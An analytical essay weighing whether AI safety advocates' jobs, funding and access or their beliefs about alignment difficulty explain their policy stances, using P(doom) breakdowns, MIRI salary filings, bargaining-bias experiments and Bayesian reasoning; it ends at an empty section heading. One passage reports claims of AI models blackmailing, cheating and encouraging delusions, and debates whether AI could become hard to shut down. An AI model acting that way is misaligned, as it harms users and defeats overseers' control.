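# Do AI safety advocates' jobs, funding and access explain their policy positions better than their beliefs about alignment difficulty?

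## What has to be explained, and what each explanation predicts

AI safety advocates press companies, governments and the public to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, at worst human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They disagree about how to do this. Some want AI companies to adopt safety rules, and want laws requiring them to disclose what they do. Others want governments to prepare ways to slow AI development, and still others want an enforced stop.

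One explanation for the split is that people disagree about alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to make very capable AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Someone who expects ordinary engineering to solve the problem can settle for rules, while someone who thinks nobody knows how to solve it has reason to want AI development stopped. The rival explanation is that people advocate what suits their institutional position, meaning the combination of their employer, financial stake, funders, career prospects and access to policymakers. Both explanations predict that AI company employees will ask for weaker restrictions than outsiders do, so observing this difference does little to show which explanation is better.

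Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei put similar odds on AI going badly wrong but support different policies. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and left Google in 2023, estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity once someone has developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Fortune. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable models. He told Fortune (2023) that there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk of things going wrong, and he raised the figure to 25% in an interview that Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported, so his estimate is, if anything, higher than Hinton's. Yet Hinton signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Three months later, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally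 untenable" and recommended limited rules while evidence accumulates.

The two men's different jobs may not explain why they favor different policies despite apparently similar risk estimates. Their figures may not count the same outcomes. Amodei also gives a reason for his stance that has little to do with alignment, which is that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. His stance has also changed while he has kept the same job. In July 2026, six months after that essay, he signed a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down.

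### From company rules to a halt

Six stances cover most of the range, from the least demanding to the most.

1. Voluntary company policies leave the rules to the developers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that the company wrote for itself, is one example. What a company adopts voluntarily it can also drop: The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Anthropic abandoned one of the policy's unilateral commitments in February 2026.
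2. Transparency laws oblige large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main American cases. Neither applies to companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, as Amodei points out.
3. Pre-release approval would let a government body keep a model off the market until it passes safety tests. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports something close to this: labs that fail testing and safety requirements would have to pause training until they pass.
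4. Building the means to slow down comes before any decision to use them. "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that Amodei signed, belongs here. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies put their names to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked for technical and governance tools to pace AI development, and did not ask anyone to change the pace now.
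5. A conditional slowdown means slowing or pausing only if a stated danger sign appears or other developers do the same. Anthropic moved towards this in June 2026, when it wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause. It added that a meaningful pause would need broad international cooperation, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reported.
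6. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, usually by international agreement. The prohibition that Hinton signed belongs at this end, and so does the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The last two positions, a conditional slowdown and a halt, are similar. The ban in the prohibition statement would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely. So both camps accept that development might continue under some conditions and stop under others. But supporters of a conditional slowdown would let work proceed until someone shows it is dangerous, while supporters of a halt would stop it until someone shows it is safe. A person's stance therefore depends partly on where they place the burden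 of proof, and two people who agree on every technical fact could place it differently.

People also hold several of these stances at once. In September 2026, after three state AI safety laws had passed, their lead authors published a letter calling on the companies to agree on a shared pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). Signing the statement doesn't show which stance a person holds either, because it commits signatories only to preparation. Among the OpenAI signatories whom Mowshowitz quotes, Micah Carroll wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping.

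A few organisations recur in this debate. The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, worked for years on alignment theory and now campaigns for an international treaty against building superintelligence. ControlAI is a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers in Britain and the United States to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI, a grassroots movement with a separate American organisation, seeks a treaty to pause frontier AI until developers can proceed safely. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is a grant-maker that funds much of the non-profit AI safety field.

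### Why P(doom) is a poor measure of alignment difficulty

To test the first explanation one needs to know what people believe about alignment. What most of them have supplied is a P(doom), a personal probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of control. The two are related, but a simple formula shows how far apart they can drift:

P(doom) = b × f + o

Here b is the chance that someone builds AI capable of overpowering humanity in the period in question, f is the chance that humans lose control of that AI if it is built, and o is the added chance of every other outcome the speaker counts as doom. Only f depends much on alignment difficulty, and it also depends on how careful the speaker expects developers to be.

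Suppose three people all answer 20%. Alice thinks alignment is very hard (f = 80%) but that governments will probably stop anyone from building the dangerous systems (b = 25%). Bob is sure that companies will build them (b = 100%) but thinks alignment will probably work (f = 20%). Carol is also sure that companies will build them (b = 100%) and barely worries about alignment (f = 5%), but she sees a 15% chance that terrorists or dictators use AI to cause a catastrophe. An analyst who recorded only the 20% would conclude that the three agree about risk, and might then attribute every difference in their policy positions to their jobs.

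Real estimates have this problem. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* notes that the remaining 60% in the estimate by Joep Meindertsma, the movement's founder, consists largely of "we can pause", which leaves 40% for doom. If, say, 50 of the 60 points stand for worlds with a pause, then worlds without one make up the other 50 points, and 40 of those are doom. His chance of doom without a pause is then 80%. His 40% therefore includes a forecast of his own campaign's success. This can reverse the expected relationship, because an activist who becomes convinced that a halt is achievable will campaign harder for it and report a lower P(doom).

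Definitions also vary. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Speakers often leave out the time horizon. Hinton's figure is for AI wiping out humans after superintelligence arrives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Amodei may well have answered a broader question than Hinton did. His 25% was for things going "really, really badly", and his essay covers five kinds of risk, including terrorism, dictatorship, economic disruption and AI systems acting on their own.

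Statements about alignment itself are more useful than the percentages. Amodei rejects the argument from first principles that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable", though he calls it a real risk and not trivial to address. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if people build it without more robust alignment, Axios reported. This view does not depend on when superintelligence might arrive or whether governments will step in, so it reflects his belief about alignment difficulty much more directly than a percentage would. He had just accepted a senior role at a frontier lab, so pessimism about alignment does not keep everyone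 out of such roles.

### The four parts of institutional position

"They work for a lab" covers several different pressures. They can pull in different directions, and each leaves its own traces.

Employment and equity are the most visible interests. A halt would threaten salaries and projects, and it could also cost employees at Anthropic a great deal of wealth, since the company, according to Axios, was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that people with equity in Anthropic or OpenAI are partly hoping that their company wins. But equity could also give people a reason to play the danger up. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that critics accuse the labs of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations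 and attract regulation that favours incumbents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, evidently had this suspicion in mind when he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up" its valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A financial stake explains neither position if it can be used to explain both playing the danger down and playing it up, so anyone who wants to test the effect of money has to say in advance which way it should push.

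Funding matters most for non-profits. A group that depends on a few donors may avoid positions those donors dislike, and this applies equally whether the donors want a halt to AI development or find the idea embarrassing. A funder can also shift the field's average stance without changing anybody's mind, by paying organisations that already agree with it, which then hire more staff and publish more reports.

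Career prospects can affect people who have never worked for a lab. A doctoral student who hopes for a research post at Google DeepMind, or a policy analyst who hopes for one in government, has a reason to seem reasonable to a future employer. Reputation within the field can have a similar effect. Elmore recalls that when she first asked AI safety people why they did not take their concerns to the public, they answered that the subject was too weird and would make the community look bad.

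Access can mean meetings with officials, and an advocate who wants them regularly may ask for what those officials can imagine granting. Researchers outside the labs need access to the models themselves, and Elmore argues that they "completely depend" on the companies for it. Halt campaigners have reason to seek access too, and Elmore moved from San Francisco to Washington to be closer to elected officials. If access moderates advocates' positions, PauseAI's positions should become more moderate over time.

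### How belief, employer and stance could connect

"Employer" here means an advocate's whole institutional position, and "belief" means their belief about how difficult alignment is. An advocate can arrive at a public stance by four main routes.

The simplest explanation is that beliefs determine policy positions. A researcher who concludes that alignment is hard asks for a halt, and would have done so in any job. Employer and position can still be correlated, because people who find alignment tractable are more willing to join a lab, and a lab may be more willing to hire them. This selection makes the employer appear to influence its staff's positions when it has only brought together people who already held similar views.

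In a second route, beliefs influence where people work, and the job then shapes their policy position. A researcher who thinks alignment is difficult but solvable might join a lab to help solve it. There, the researcher has a project that a halt would end and colleagues who favour company safeguards, and starts to argue for those safeguards too. The same person, with the same belief, might have demanded a treaty after taking a job at a campaign group instead.

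Working for an employer may also change a person's beliefs about alignment, and so their policy position. This could happen through motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because it suits one's interests or loyalties, or through learning. Lab employees see unreleased models and work on alignment every day, and Amodei argues that people who do not build AI systems are badly calibrated about how often tidy theories turn out wrong. A change of mind after joining a lab, or after years among campaigners, could therefore reflect bias, knowledge or both. If a bigger financial stake simply made people more complacent, senior lab employees should be less concerned than junior ones, since they presumably own more shares. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. That is one insider's impression,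 though, and it would not persuade a sceptic who thinks the companies promote fear of AI for commercial gain.

Finally, an employer can change someone's public stance without changing their belief. An employee may stay quiet to keep a job or permission to give interviews. An advocate may choose strategic moderation, publicly asking for less than they think necessary to keep credibility or access. Coxon described something like this when he wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, lab employees' public statements are weak evidence of what they think. But Hubinger replied under his own name, while employed at Anthropic, that he agreed with Coxon, so any constraint there did not prevent him from saying so.

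### Reasons that are neither

Views about geopolitics and whether a halt could be enforced may be among the strongest influences on a person's stance, and they are distinct from both alignment beliefs and institutional position. Amodei argues against stopping mainly because he sees no way to persuade China and other authoritarian states to stop, and no mechanism to enforce an agreement. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, the countries that complied could not force a large and powerful state to do the same, and that a pause that did work would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Someone who accepted these arguments could decide not to campaign for a halt even if they believed alignment was close to impossible.

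People also differ in how much they trust government. Amodei warns that regulation often backfires, especially when technology changes fast. Elmore thinks even a technical solution to alignment would be worth little without proper governance. People differ in how much risk they will tolerate, too. Elmore puts her P(doom) at 50% to 60% but says this is not why she wants a pause. She finds the present risk intolerable whether or not disaster is the more likely outcome.

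Views about rivals may explain why Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger has stayed, although they had similar fears. Coxon says that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, Calcalist reported. He no longer finds that argument good enough, while Hubinger thinks the company is trying its best. They differ here more in their career decisions than in their policies, because Coxon's post did not suggest any new legislation, as Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

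These other reasons make the effect of a job hard to measure. "If we stop, someone worse will get there first" is a serious argument, but also a very convenient one for someone who wants to continue. Suppose an analyst compares lab employees with outsiders who hold the same views about China. The comparison is fair if the employees held those views before they joined, but if they learned them at the lab, it removes part of the influence it was meant to detect. The analyst can't tell from a single survey whether the views or the job came first.

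Comparing professions does not distinguish the four routes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that safety researchers and industry engineers differ both in their beliefs about risk and in how soon they want very capable AI. All four routes would produce that result. Distinguishing them requires cases where either belief or job varies while the other stays fixed. The predictions below are for each route acting alone, although real people will often mix them.

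| Route to a public stance | Colleagues who disagree about alignment difficulty | People who change jobs | People whose beliefs change while their job does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief → stance | They advocate different policies, in line with their beliefs | Stance stays the same unless belief has changed | Stance changes with belief |
| Belief → employer → stance | They advocate similar policies despite the disagreement | A change of belief may prompt the move; stance changes after it | Stance stays the same until the person leaves |
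| Employer → belief → stance | Their beliefs converge the longer they stay; any remaining disagreement shows in their stances | Belief drifts towards the new employer's view after the move, and stance follows | Stance changes with belief, and most changes of belief bring people closer to the employer's view |
| Employer → stance, belief unchanged | Public stances match; private views differ | Public stance changes soon after the move; private view does not | Private statements change; public ones do not |
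| Other reasons (China, feasibility, government, tolerance for risk) → stance | Stances follow views on these matters, whatever each colleague thinks about alignment | Stance stays the same unless the new job changes those views | Little or no change in stance |

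## Weighing the charge that the other side reasons from self-interest

People on every side of this debate accuse their opponents of believing what serves their own interests. If they are right, people's jobs shape their beliefs about alignment as well as their public positions. But the accusation is easy to make and rarely comes with evidence about the person accused.

Both of the main charges came up in an online argument in early 2026, and two of the people accused replied. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all valuable work in the economy, started the argument. It attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Someone reposted the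 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety advocates, where much of the thread was about who was making money from which opinion.

### Comfortable optimism

Nick Laing, a member of the forum, thought the essay's arguments were reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith. He pointed out that its writers run a company that aims to speed up AI until humans no longer do most valuable work, and said he would have been more open to the same arguments from researchers or philosophers who did not run such a company. He generally dislikes accusations of motivated reasoning but makes an exception for extreme cases, in which he included companies that try to accelerate AI, tobacco companies and government propaganda.

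Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, conceded that money was a more plausible influence on him than on Yudkowsky, because he stood to profit far more. But he said he had formed his views before he had any such stake, and he pointed to hundreds of comments, posts and messages from 2023 onwards in which he questioned the arguments for AI risk and the proposals for a pause. He also doubted that writing essays was the profitable choice, since he could have kept quiet or started a company that did the same work but called itself safety-focused. Another commenter replied that this shows only that Barnett isn't lying. The commenter argued that motivated reasoning is largely about deceiving oneself and maintaining a coherent story about oneself, and that people will give up a good deal to do that.

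Safety staff at frontier labs, and moderates more broadly, say openly that they are worried, so they face a different version of the charge. Critics think they settle on a level of worry that lets them continue their work. A researcher who decides that ordinary machine-learning work will probably solve alignment can take an interesting, well-paid and admired job at a lab with a clear conscience, while one who decides that it won't has to leave or explain why they are helping. Equity, or the hope of a job at a lab, adds to the incentive. Critics make the same charge about moderates' grants and their caution in front of politicians.

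Lab staff can reply that the same reasoning applies to pessimists, since someone who believes that only theoretical work or a treaty can help can avoid the fierce competition of mainstream machine learning and take a pleasant non-profit job. They can also point to decisions that cost their employers money. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had given up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. That cost was real, but it had little to do with alignment, and Anthropic could afford it, since by Amodei's account its annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

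### Paid alarm

A commenter who objected to Laing's accusation applied the same reasoning to MIRI. The commenter wrote that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that they would probably lose this income if they announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low. The commenter added that their incentive might even be stronger than the one at Mechanize, because engineers who build AI could switch to safety work, while Yudkowsky and Soares would struggle to use their experience anywhere else.

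The pay figures are accurate. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), an annual filing required of large American charities, lists 2024 pay of $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares, plus roughly $12,000 and $11,000 in other compensation. The earlier filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* seem to weaken the case that pay explains their opinions.

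| Year | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay | Donations to MIRI | MIRI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $147,697 | $128,290 | $4.5 million | $6.1 million |
| 2020 | $149,829 | $129,935 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million |
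| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million |

Yudkowsky's pay tripled between 2022 and 2023, long after he had reached his conclusions. The commenter who brought up the salaries dated MIRI's core views to about 2005, and MIRI still paid Yudkowsky only $103,120 in 2014. So his current salary can't have caused his views, although it could make them harder to give up.

The fall in MIRI's donations is some evidence against the charge, because it suggests that louder warnings don't reliably bring in more money. MIRI received $25.8 million in 2021 and about $3.4 million over the next three years combined, a period in which, by Yudkowsky's account, it was turning from research towards warning the public. In 2024 donations did not quite cover Yudkowsky's pay, and MIRI met most of its costs from savings. The warnings may not have caused the fall, since the 2021 total may include an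 exceptional gift and donors may have seen little need to support a charity with almost $30 million in reserve.

The claim that MIRI's people have nowhere else to go is also doubtful. Soares worked as an engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined. Hubinger, now at Anthropic, was on MIRI's payroll at about $150,000 in 2022. A former MIRI intern wrote in the thread that $600,000 is not much by the standards of the AI industry, where OpenAI was offering new researchers on its catastrophic-risk team $310,000 to $460,000 plus equity. MIRI paid the programmer Edward Kmett $599,902 in 2021, over three times what Yudkowsky earned that year. Yudkowsky's market value is harder to judge. One commenter thought a lab would gain billions of dollars from his and Soares's endorsement, which would mean they are giving up a great deal of money by sounding the alarm. Others called that close to nonsense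 and doubted that Yudkowsky has the skills for even a junior job building modern AI.

Yudkowsky replied that someone had given him a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He also said he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for an attempt to build advanced AI as fast as possible, that alignment might be a problem. In the early 2020s he declared that technical work on alignment would not finish in time. If his account is right, he has twice risked his funding to say something unwelcome. But both times he became more alarmed, and the charge is that he could not afford to become less alarmed.

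Laing called the comparison with MIRI fair but still thought a start-up founder had the stronger incentive. Whether that is right depends on how people value money. Another commenter suggested that a 1% chance of earning 100 times more adds less to a person's welfare than the certainty of earning twice as much, because each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. On that view, a secure salary at a non-profit could influence someone more than shares that will probably be worth nothing. Status may matter more than salary or shares. Some people treat Yudkowsky almost as a prophet, and he would presumably lose that status if he recanted.

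### Regulatory capture and marketing

Critics who doubt that AI could cause extinction aim the charge at everyone who warns of it. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, compared supporters of AI regulation to supporters of alcohol prohibition. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because they made fortunes selling alcohol illegally. He argued that AI's bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. He added that a cynic would also count some apparent Baptists as bootleggers, because their universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets pay them to attack AI.

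Andreessen wrote that he would not normally question people's motives, but did so here because he thought believers in AI catastrophe had offered no testable hypothesis and could not say what would prove them wrong. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* replied that he psychoanalysed his critics instead of addressing the issue, and that on the issue itself he said only that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. Point Nine is also a venture capital firm, so a stake in technology start-ups does not determine what an investor thinks about AI risk. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, turned the charge of self-interest on Andreessen by recalling that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. He has an obvious stake in this argument too. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado,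 2023), a conversation his firm published the same month, he said that the free market should decide AI's future, a policy that would suit a firm with money in AI start-ups.

The most prominent accusation of this kind came from the White House. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), about AI systems too complex for anyone to fully explain or predict, which he found "inherently very scary". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on 14 October 2025 by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry steers its regulators into serving its interests. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a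 wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side, as Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei gave a fuller answer:

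- Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from California's SB 53.
- Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would hurt itself by damaging them.
- It would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and supported a state law because Congress was moving too slowly.

The exemption answers the specific claim about start-ups well, because a company trying to keep small rivals out would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them. But it doesn't rule out other self-interested motives. Anthropic had already written the kind of safety protocols SB 53 covers, so the law costs it little and might cost a less prepared competitor of the same size more. Amodei was also protecting a relationship with the government. He cited a $200 million defence agreement, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism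 From White House Official* (2025) noted how much he stressed the company's agreement with the administration. However, picking a public fight with the White House over regulation is an odd way for a government contractor to seek advantage. Neither Sacks nor Amodei offered evidence about what Anthropic's leaders privately believe.

A related argument is that alarm works as advertising. The writer Cory Doctorow, in *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), called worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". A company that warns its product might end the world also implies that the product is immensely powerful, and investors will pay for a powerful product. Warnings may even work better than promises, because people discount a salesman's optimism but tend to take talk of danger seriously.

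The marketing explanation is plausible for claims about how powerful AI will become, but much less so for claims about alignment. An AI company's ideal sales message is that its technology is enormously powerful and that the company knows how to control it. Hubinger undercut the second part when he wrote that Anthropic, his employer, has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and customers and regulators could hold that against the company. Marketing also can't explain alarm among people with nothing to sell, some of whom were warning about AI years before the labs had a product. An analyst using this argument should therefore ask which claim a lab employee is making and whether it would appeal to buyers.

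### A motive for every view

The charge of self-interest can't help anyone choose between the sides, because critics can make it against every position on AI. Equity in a lab can explain both calm and alarm among its staff. A campaigner for a halt needs donors, an investor who sees no danger has investments to protect, and even an unpaid sceptic may enjoy embarrassing self-important people. People who warn about nuclear war or climate change can face the same charge, and anyone who dismissed climate scientists because they live on research grants would have reached the wrong conclusion.

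This objection defeats the bare assertion that someone has a motive, but not a charge supported by further evidence. It is fair to scrutinise tobacco companies' motives, but, as a commenter pointed out to Laing, that is because experts agree that tobacco is harmful and the companies have a documented history of deception. A comparable case against a lab or a campaign group would need evidence that its views had changed with its interests, or that it had made public claims its own staff knew to be false.

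Money may also matter less than the charge assumes. Barnett thinks people overestimate its influence and underestimate that of friends and colleagues. He compares AI advocates with billionaires who support higher taxes on themselves. In his view, both lose almost nothing by favouring a policy that would hurt them, because one person's vote or essay hardly ever changes policy. This seems right for a junior researcher, but the argument is weaker for someone like Amodei, whose words can affect whether a bill passes.

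Honest belief could also produce the pattern that critics find suspicious. Someone who becomes convinced that AI threatens everyone alive has good reason to raise money, found an organisation and hire people to spread the warning, while someone unconvinced by the same arguments will do something else. Most people whose job is to warn about extinction would therefore believe in the danger even if pay had never affected anyone's judgement.

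### How a role shifts honest judgement

Experiments on legal bargaining show that a stake can bias people's judgement even when they are trying to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of students played the plaintiff and the defendant in a dispute based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Each then privately guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. Their opponent never saw the guess, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and delay added to their costs. If they failed, the judge's figure decided the payment.

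The experimenters varied when the students learned which side they were on. In 47 pairs, they learned it before reading the file, and the plaintiffs' guesses at the award averaged $18,555 higher than the defendants'. In another 47 pairs, they learned it only after reading the file and writing down their guesses, and the gap was $6,936, which could be due to chance. Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% of the other pairs. Since everyone had the same information and a reason to guess accurately, the students who knew their side most likely gave more weight to the facts that helped it as they read.

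Warning people about the bias did not remove it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, described a version of the experiment in which students first read about the bias and took a short test on it. They became better at predicting that their opponent's guess would be skewed, but did not change their own guesses. The argument over AI looks much the same, with each side alert to the other's incentives.

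Some of this applies to AI. The students were assigned their roles at random, the stakes were a few dollars and the exercise took an afternoon, so a small interest is evidently enough to bias how someone reads mixed evidence. Barnett and Yudkowsky both say in their defence that their opinions came before their money. Students who judged the case before they had a side showed little bias, which supports that defence for the two men's original opinions. But both have kept reading new evidence since they acquired a stake, and on that evidence they are in the same position as the students who knew their side before they started reading.

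A gap of $18,555 in a $100,000 lawsuit has no equivalent in beliefs about alignment, so the experiment cannot show how large the bias is among AI advocates. Their bias could be larger because they hold their roles for years, among friends who share them, and no judge will issue a ruling that corrects them. It could also be smaller because they have time to think, critics who will point out their mistakes, and a reputation to lose by being wrong. Real advocates also choose their roles, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference between lab staff and halt campaigners comes from the influence of their roles and how much from selection into them.

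### Discounting what a speaker says

A listener who suspects bias can give a speaker's word less weight without ignoring it. Suppose the listener starts with even odds that alignment is manageable or hard, and then hears a well-informed speaker say that it is manageable. How far the listener should move depends on how much more often the speaker would say this if it were true than if it were false:

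odds of "manageable" after hearing it = odds before × (chance the speaker says it if it is true ÷ chance the speaker says it if it is false)

A neutral speaker might call alignment "manageable" 90% of the time if it is manageable and 30% of the time if it is hard. The ratio is 90 ÷ 30 = 3, so hearing the claim moves a listener from even odds to three to one, or a 75% probability that alignment is manageable. A speaker with a stake in optimism might make the same claim 98% of the time if it is true and 70% of the time if it is false. The ratio is then 1.4, so the claim is still evidence, but weak evidence that raises the probability from 50% to only 58%.

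If the same speaker says "hard", their stake strengthens the evidence instead of weakening it, because they are so unlikely to say it by mistake. They say "hard" in 30% of cases where alignment is hard and only 2% of cases where it is manageable, so the ratio is 15 and the probability that alignment is hard rises to 94%. The neutral speaker says "hard" in 70% and 10% of those cases, which gives a ratio of 7 and a probability of 88%.

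This is the logic of a statement against interest, one that would lose the speaker money, status or access if people believed it. American courts admit some hearsay on the similar ground that people seldom invent things that damage themselves. A lab employee who says that nobody knows how to align superintelligence may be making such a statement. A halt campaigner who said that alignment research was going better than expected would be making one too. With the same numbers reversed, the campaigner's saying "hard" would raise the probability of "hard" only to 58%, while saying "manageable" would raise the probability of "manageable" to 94%.

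All of these inputs are invented, and a small change in them can overturn the result for statements against interest. Nobody has measured how often lab staff or campaigners would call alignment hard or manageable if that were false. If the speaker with a stake in optimism said "hard" in 5% of the cases where alignment was manageable, instead of 2%, the probability that alignment is hard would rise to 86%, slightly less than for the neutral speaker. The result also fails if the speaker benefits from alarm as well as optimism. Suppose a lab executive benefits from calm customers but also from talk of dangerous power, and says "hard" 30% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Hearing "hard" from this executive raises the probability that alignment is hard to only 60%, and hearing "manageable" raises the probability that it is manageable to only 53%.

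If the "alarm is marketing" argument were right, labs' warnings and reassurances would both be nearly worthless as testimony. Whether a statement counts as one against interest depends on who was listening. An employee's pessimism may annoy the sales department but impress colleagues and friends who work on AI safety. Coxon mentioned his unvested shares to try to rule out a hidden benefit of this kind.

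Agreement among many people with the same stake is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten people with a stake in optimism each said "manageable" and their errors were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply and the probability that they were right would reach 97%. But ten colleagues who hold the same shares and talk to each other regularly are likely to make the same error, in which case the tenth opinion adds almost no evidence to the first. The same is true of ten employees of a campaign group.

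### Checking the argument instead

Self-interest is a reason to discount only what readers must take on trust, because an argument whose steps they can check is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. The Mechanize essay consists mostly of steps that readers can check. For example, Barnett and colleagues dispute a central analogy in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is that evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who like ice cream, and training will likewise give AI systems preferences that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could act only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent (the standard method of training neural networks) adjusts every connection in the network directly. They conclude that the outcome of training should be far more predictable.

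One commenter addressed the point without mentioning anyone's income, and readers can judge the exchange without knowing who works where. Developers can in principle adjust every connection in a network, the commenter wrote, but in practice they choose a simple goal and a standard updating rule, which would easily fit into DNA. On this view, AI developers control what a network learns no more finely than evolution controlled what a brain learns, and perhaps less.

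The same is true of the essay's other main arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI models blackmailing, cheating and encouraging delusions as signs of "alien" drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these behaviours are recognisably human, though Laing thought some of the cases were alien enough. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers must get alignment right before AI becomes too powerful to stop, because they won't get a second chance. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and that developers can find and fix problems during that stage. Who is right depends on how gradual the middle stage will be and whether fixes that work on weaker systems keep working on stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues' shares in Mechanize have no bearing on either question.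 The commenter who had first pointed to MIRI's salaries later regretted that only one person in the thread had engaged with the substance of the essay, while so many argued about money.

Motives remain useful for deciding what to check. A reader can verify each step in an essay and still miss evidence the writer left out, and an organisation with an interest in the answer chooses which of its findings to publish. One commenter's example was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described impressive abilities in GPT-4, a model made by Microsoft's partner OpenAI. The experiments may have been sound, but readers could ask whether Microsoft would have published a report by the same researchers concluding that GPT-4 relied on shallow tricks. They could also ask whether MIRI would publish a paper that found alignment easier than expected.

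## Measuring beliefs about alignment difficulty and comparing them with policy views

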